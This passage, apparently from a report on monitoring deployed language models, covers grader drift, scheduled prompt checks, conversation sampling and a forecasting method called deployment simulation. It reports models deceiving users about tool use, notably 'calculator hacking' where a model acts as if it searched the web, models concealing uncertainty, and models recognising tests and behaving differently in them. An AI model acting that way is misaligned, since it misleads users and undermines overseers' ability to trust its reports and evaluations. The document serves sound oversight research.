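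The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. The instruction to write shorter replies passed several weeks of internal tests. When the company later investigated with a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

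Anthropic says user feedback allowed it to find the problems. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to the standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually. The service that gives other developers direct access to the model was unaffected, so a customer who tested only that service would have found no decline.

These are the companies' own accounts of their mistakes, and outsiders cannot check them against the logs. Some users quoted by Fortune did not believe that the company had fixed everything. The incidents also do not show how often testing fails, because companies rarely report the faults that tests catch before release.

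### When the grader changes

Developers often use another language model to grade an assistant's long replies, because people are slow to grade them. If the supplier updates the grading model, or the developer rewrites its instructions, the assistant's scores can change even though its behaviour has not.

Sheahan and Carroll tested how much the choice of grader affects a ranking of models. They collected replies from 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and had a language model judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, meaning contrary to how the assistant ought to behave. When they repeated the grading with a different model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order.

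This is good evidence that the ranking was stable, but little evidence that the scores were. A grader that rejected an extra 9% of every model's replies would leave the order unchanged but could push every model below an acceptance criterion. Both graders were OpenAI models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that such graders may favour OpenAI's products.

Scores also depend on what the grader can see. In a separate comparison, the grader saw only the models' final replies and tool use, not their written reasoning. The average error in predicting how often models misbehave in real use grew only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for replies in which a model conceals its uncertainty. A customer's scores could therefore change if a supplier stops disclosing the reasoning, even if the assistant stays the same.

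The bank can detect a changed grader by keeping a set of old replies and their verdicts. Suppose the old grader accepted 455 of 500 stored replies, or 91%, and the new one accepts 410, or 82%. Since the replies are identical, the drop must come from the grading. If every changed verdict went from accept to reject, people need to judge only the 45 disputed replies to see which grader is right. They should use written criteria, because human graders also change their standards as they work, as Shankar and colleagues observed.

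### Monitoring a deployed language model

#### Fixed prompts on a schedule

The simplest check for drift is to send the same prompts every day or week and compare the replies. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the operator first has to measure this ordinary variation. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than ordinary variation explains.

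Comparing individual answers can also reveal changes that total accuracy hides. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to about 8% of its answers may therefore have gone from right to wrong, while about 4% went from wrong to right. A hospital that relied on GPT-4 for the questions it newly got wrong would be worse off than the fall in total accuracy suggests.

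The choice of prompts can determine how much drift a study finds. According to Chen and colleagues, ChatLog, an earlier project that automatically recorded ChatGPT's responses over time, found mostly shifts of less than 5% on common benchmarks. They found much larger shifts on their own tasks. Fixed prompts are good for detecting changes in the model or its software if they pass through the same product that customers use, but they don't show whether customers have started using it in new ways.

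#### Samples of real conversations

The operator has to grade a sample of current conversations to keep up with new uses. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They used a language model to check each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Large samples are necessary because many of these are rare. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

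Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates while a single model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although for the most variable kinds the reverse was true. Some of the variation during deployment may come from new uses of the models. OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the figures cannot be used to separate data drift from the effects of OpenAI's own changes.

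The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and the service for developers, so the rates may be wrong for those uses.

#### Reports from users

User reports revealed, or helped to reveal, all three of the company incidents, and they cover situations that nobody thought to test. But NIST's workshop participants found such feedback unreliable, and the Claude faults show that reports of a real problem can look like ordinary complaints for a long time. Reports are more useful when they include the prompt, the reply and the time, because engineers can then match them with recent changes.

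### Tests built from past conversations

A developer that stores real conversations can also use them to test the next model before release. OpenAI researchers published an early version of this idea in 2025. Williams and colleagues developed it into a method called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
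2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions, and use them to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

Fixing the grading instructions in advance prevents a change of standard from making a forecast look better or worse than it was. The sampled conversations also reflect recent use, so no one has to guess what users will ask.

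The researchers tested deployment simulation on several models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the forecast rates correlated closely with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Deployment simulation and tests made of prompts that had caused trouble in the past both covered 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the tests.

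For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as deployment simulation. Deployment simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. This second figure overstates the method's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to be poor where a large change occurred, and a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

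The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. However, when the researchers applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to behave this way, they found that its search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have detected calculator hacking before the model's release.

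To see whether changing use had caused the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use as well as on the older ones. Any difference from the actual rates that remained with the newer conversations had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently in the test. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Over the few months between these models, data drift therefore contributed less to the forecast errors than the mismatch between the test system and the real one.

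Conversations that are two or three years old give less accurate forecasts than recent ones. Using WildChat instead of recent data raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tool use and long tasks than for the rest. Age probably explains only part of the loss of accuracy, because WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations and may have avoided sensitive subjects.

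Long tasks are also harder to simulate, because the test must not let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model, acting as judge, then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these aids. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulation against the same judge, and people or other models might notice differences that it missed.

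Some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Any resulting gap between test results and behaviour in use is present from launch, so it is not drift. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Simulations are unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI considers traditional evaluations more suitable, because testers can create the dangerous situation deliberately.
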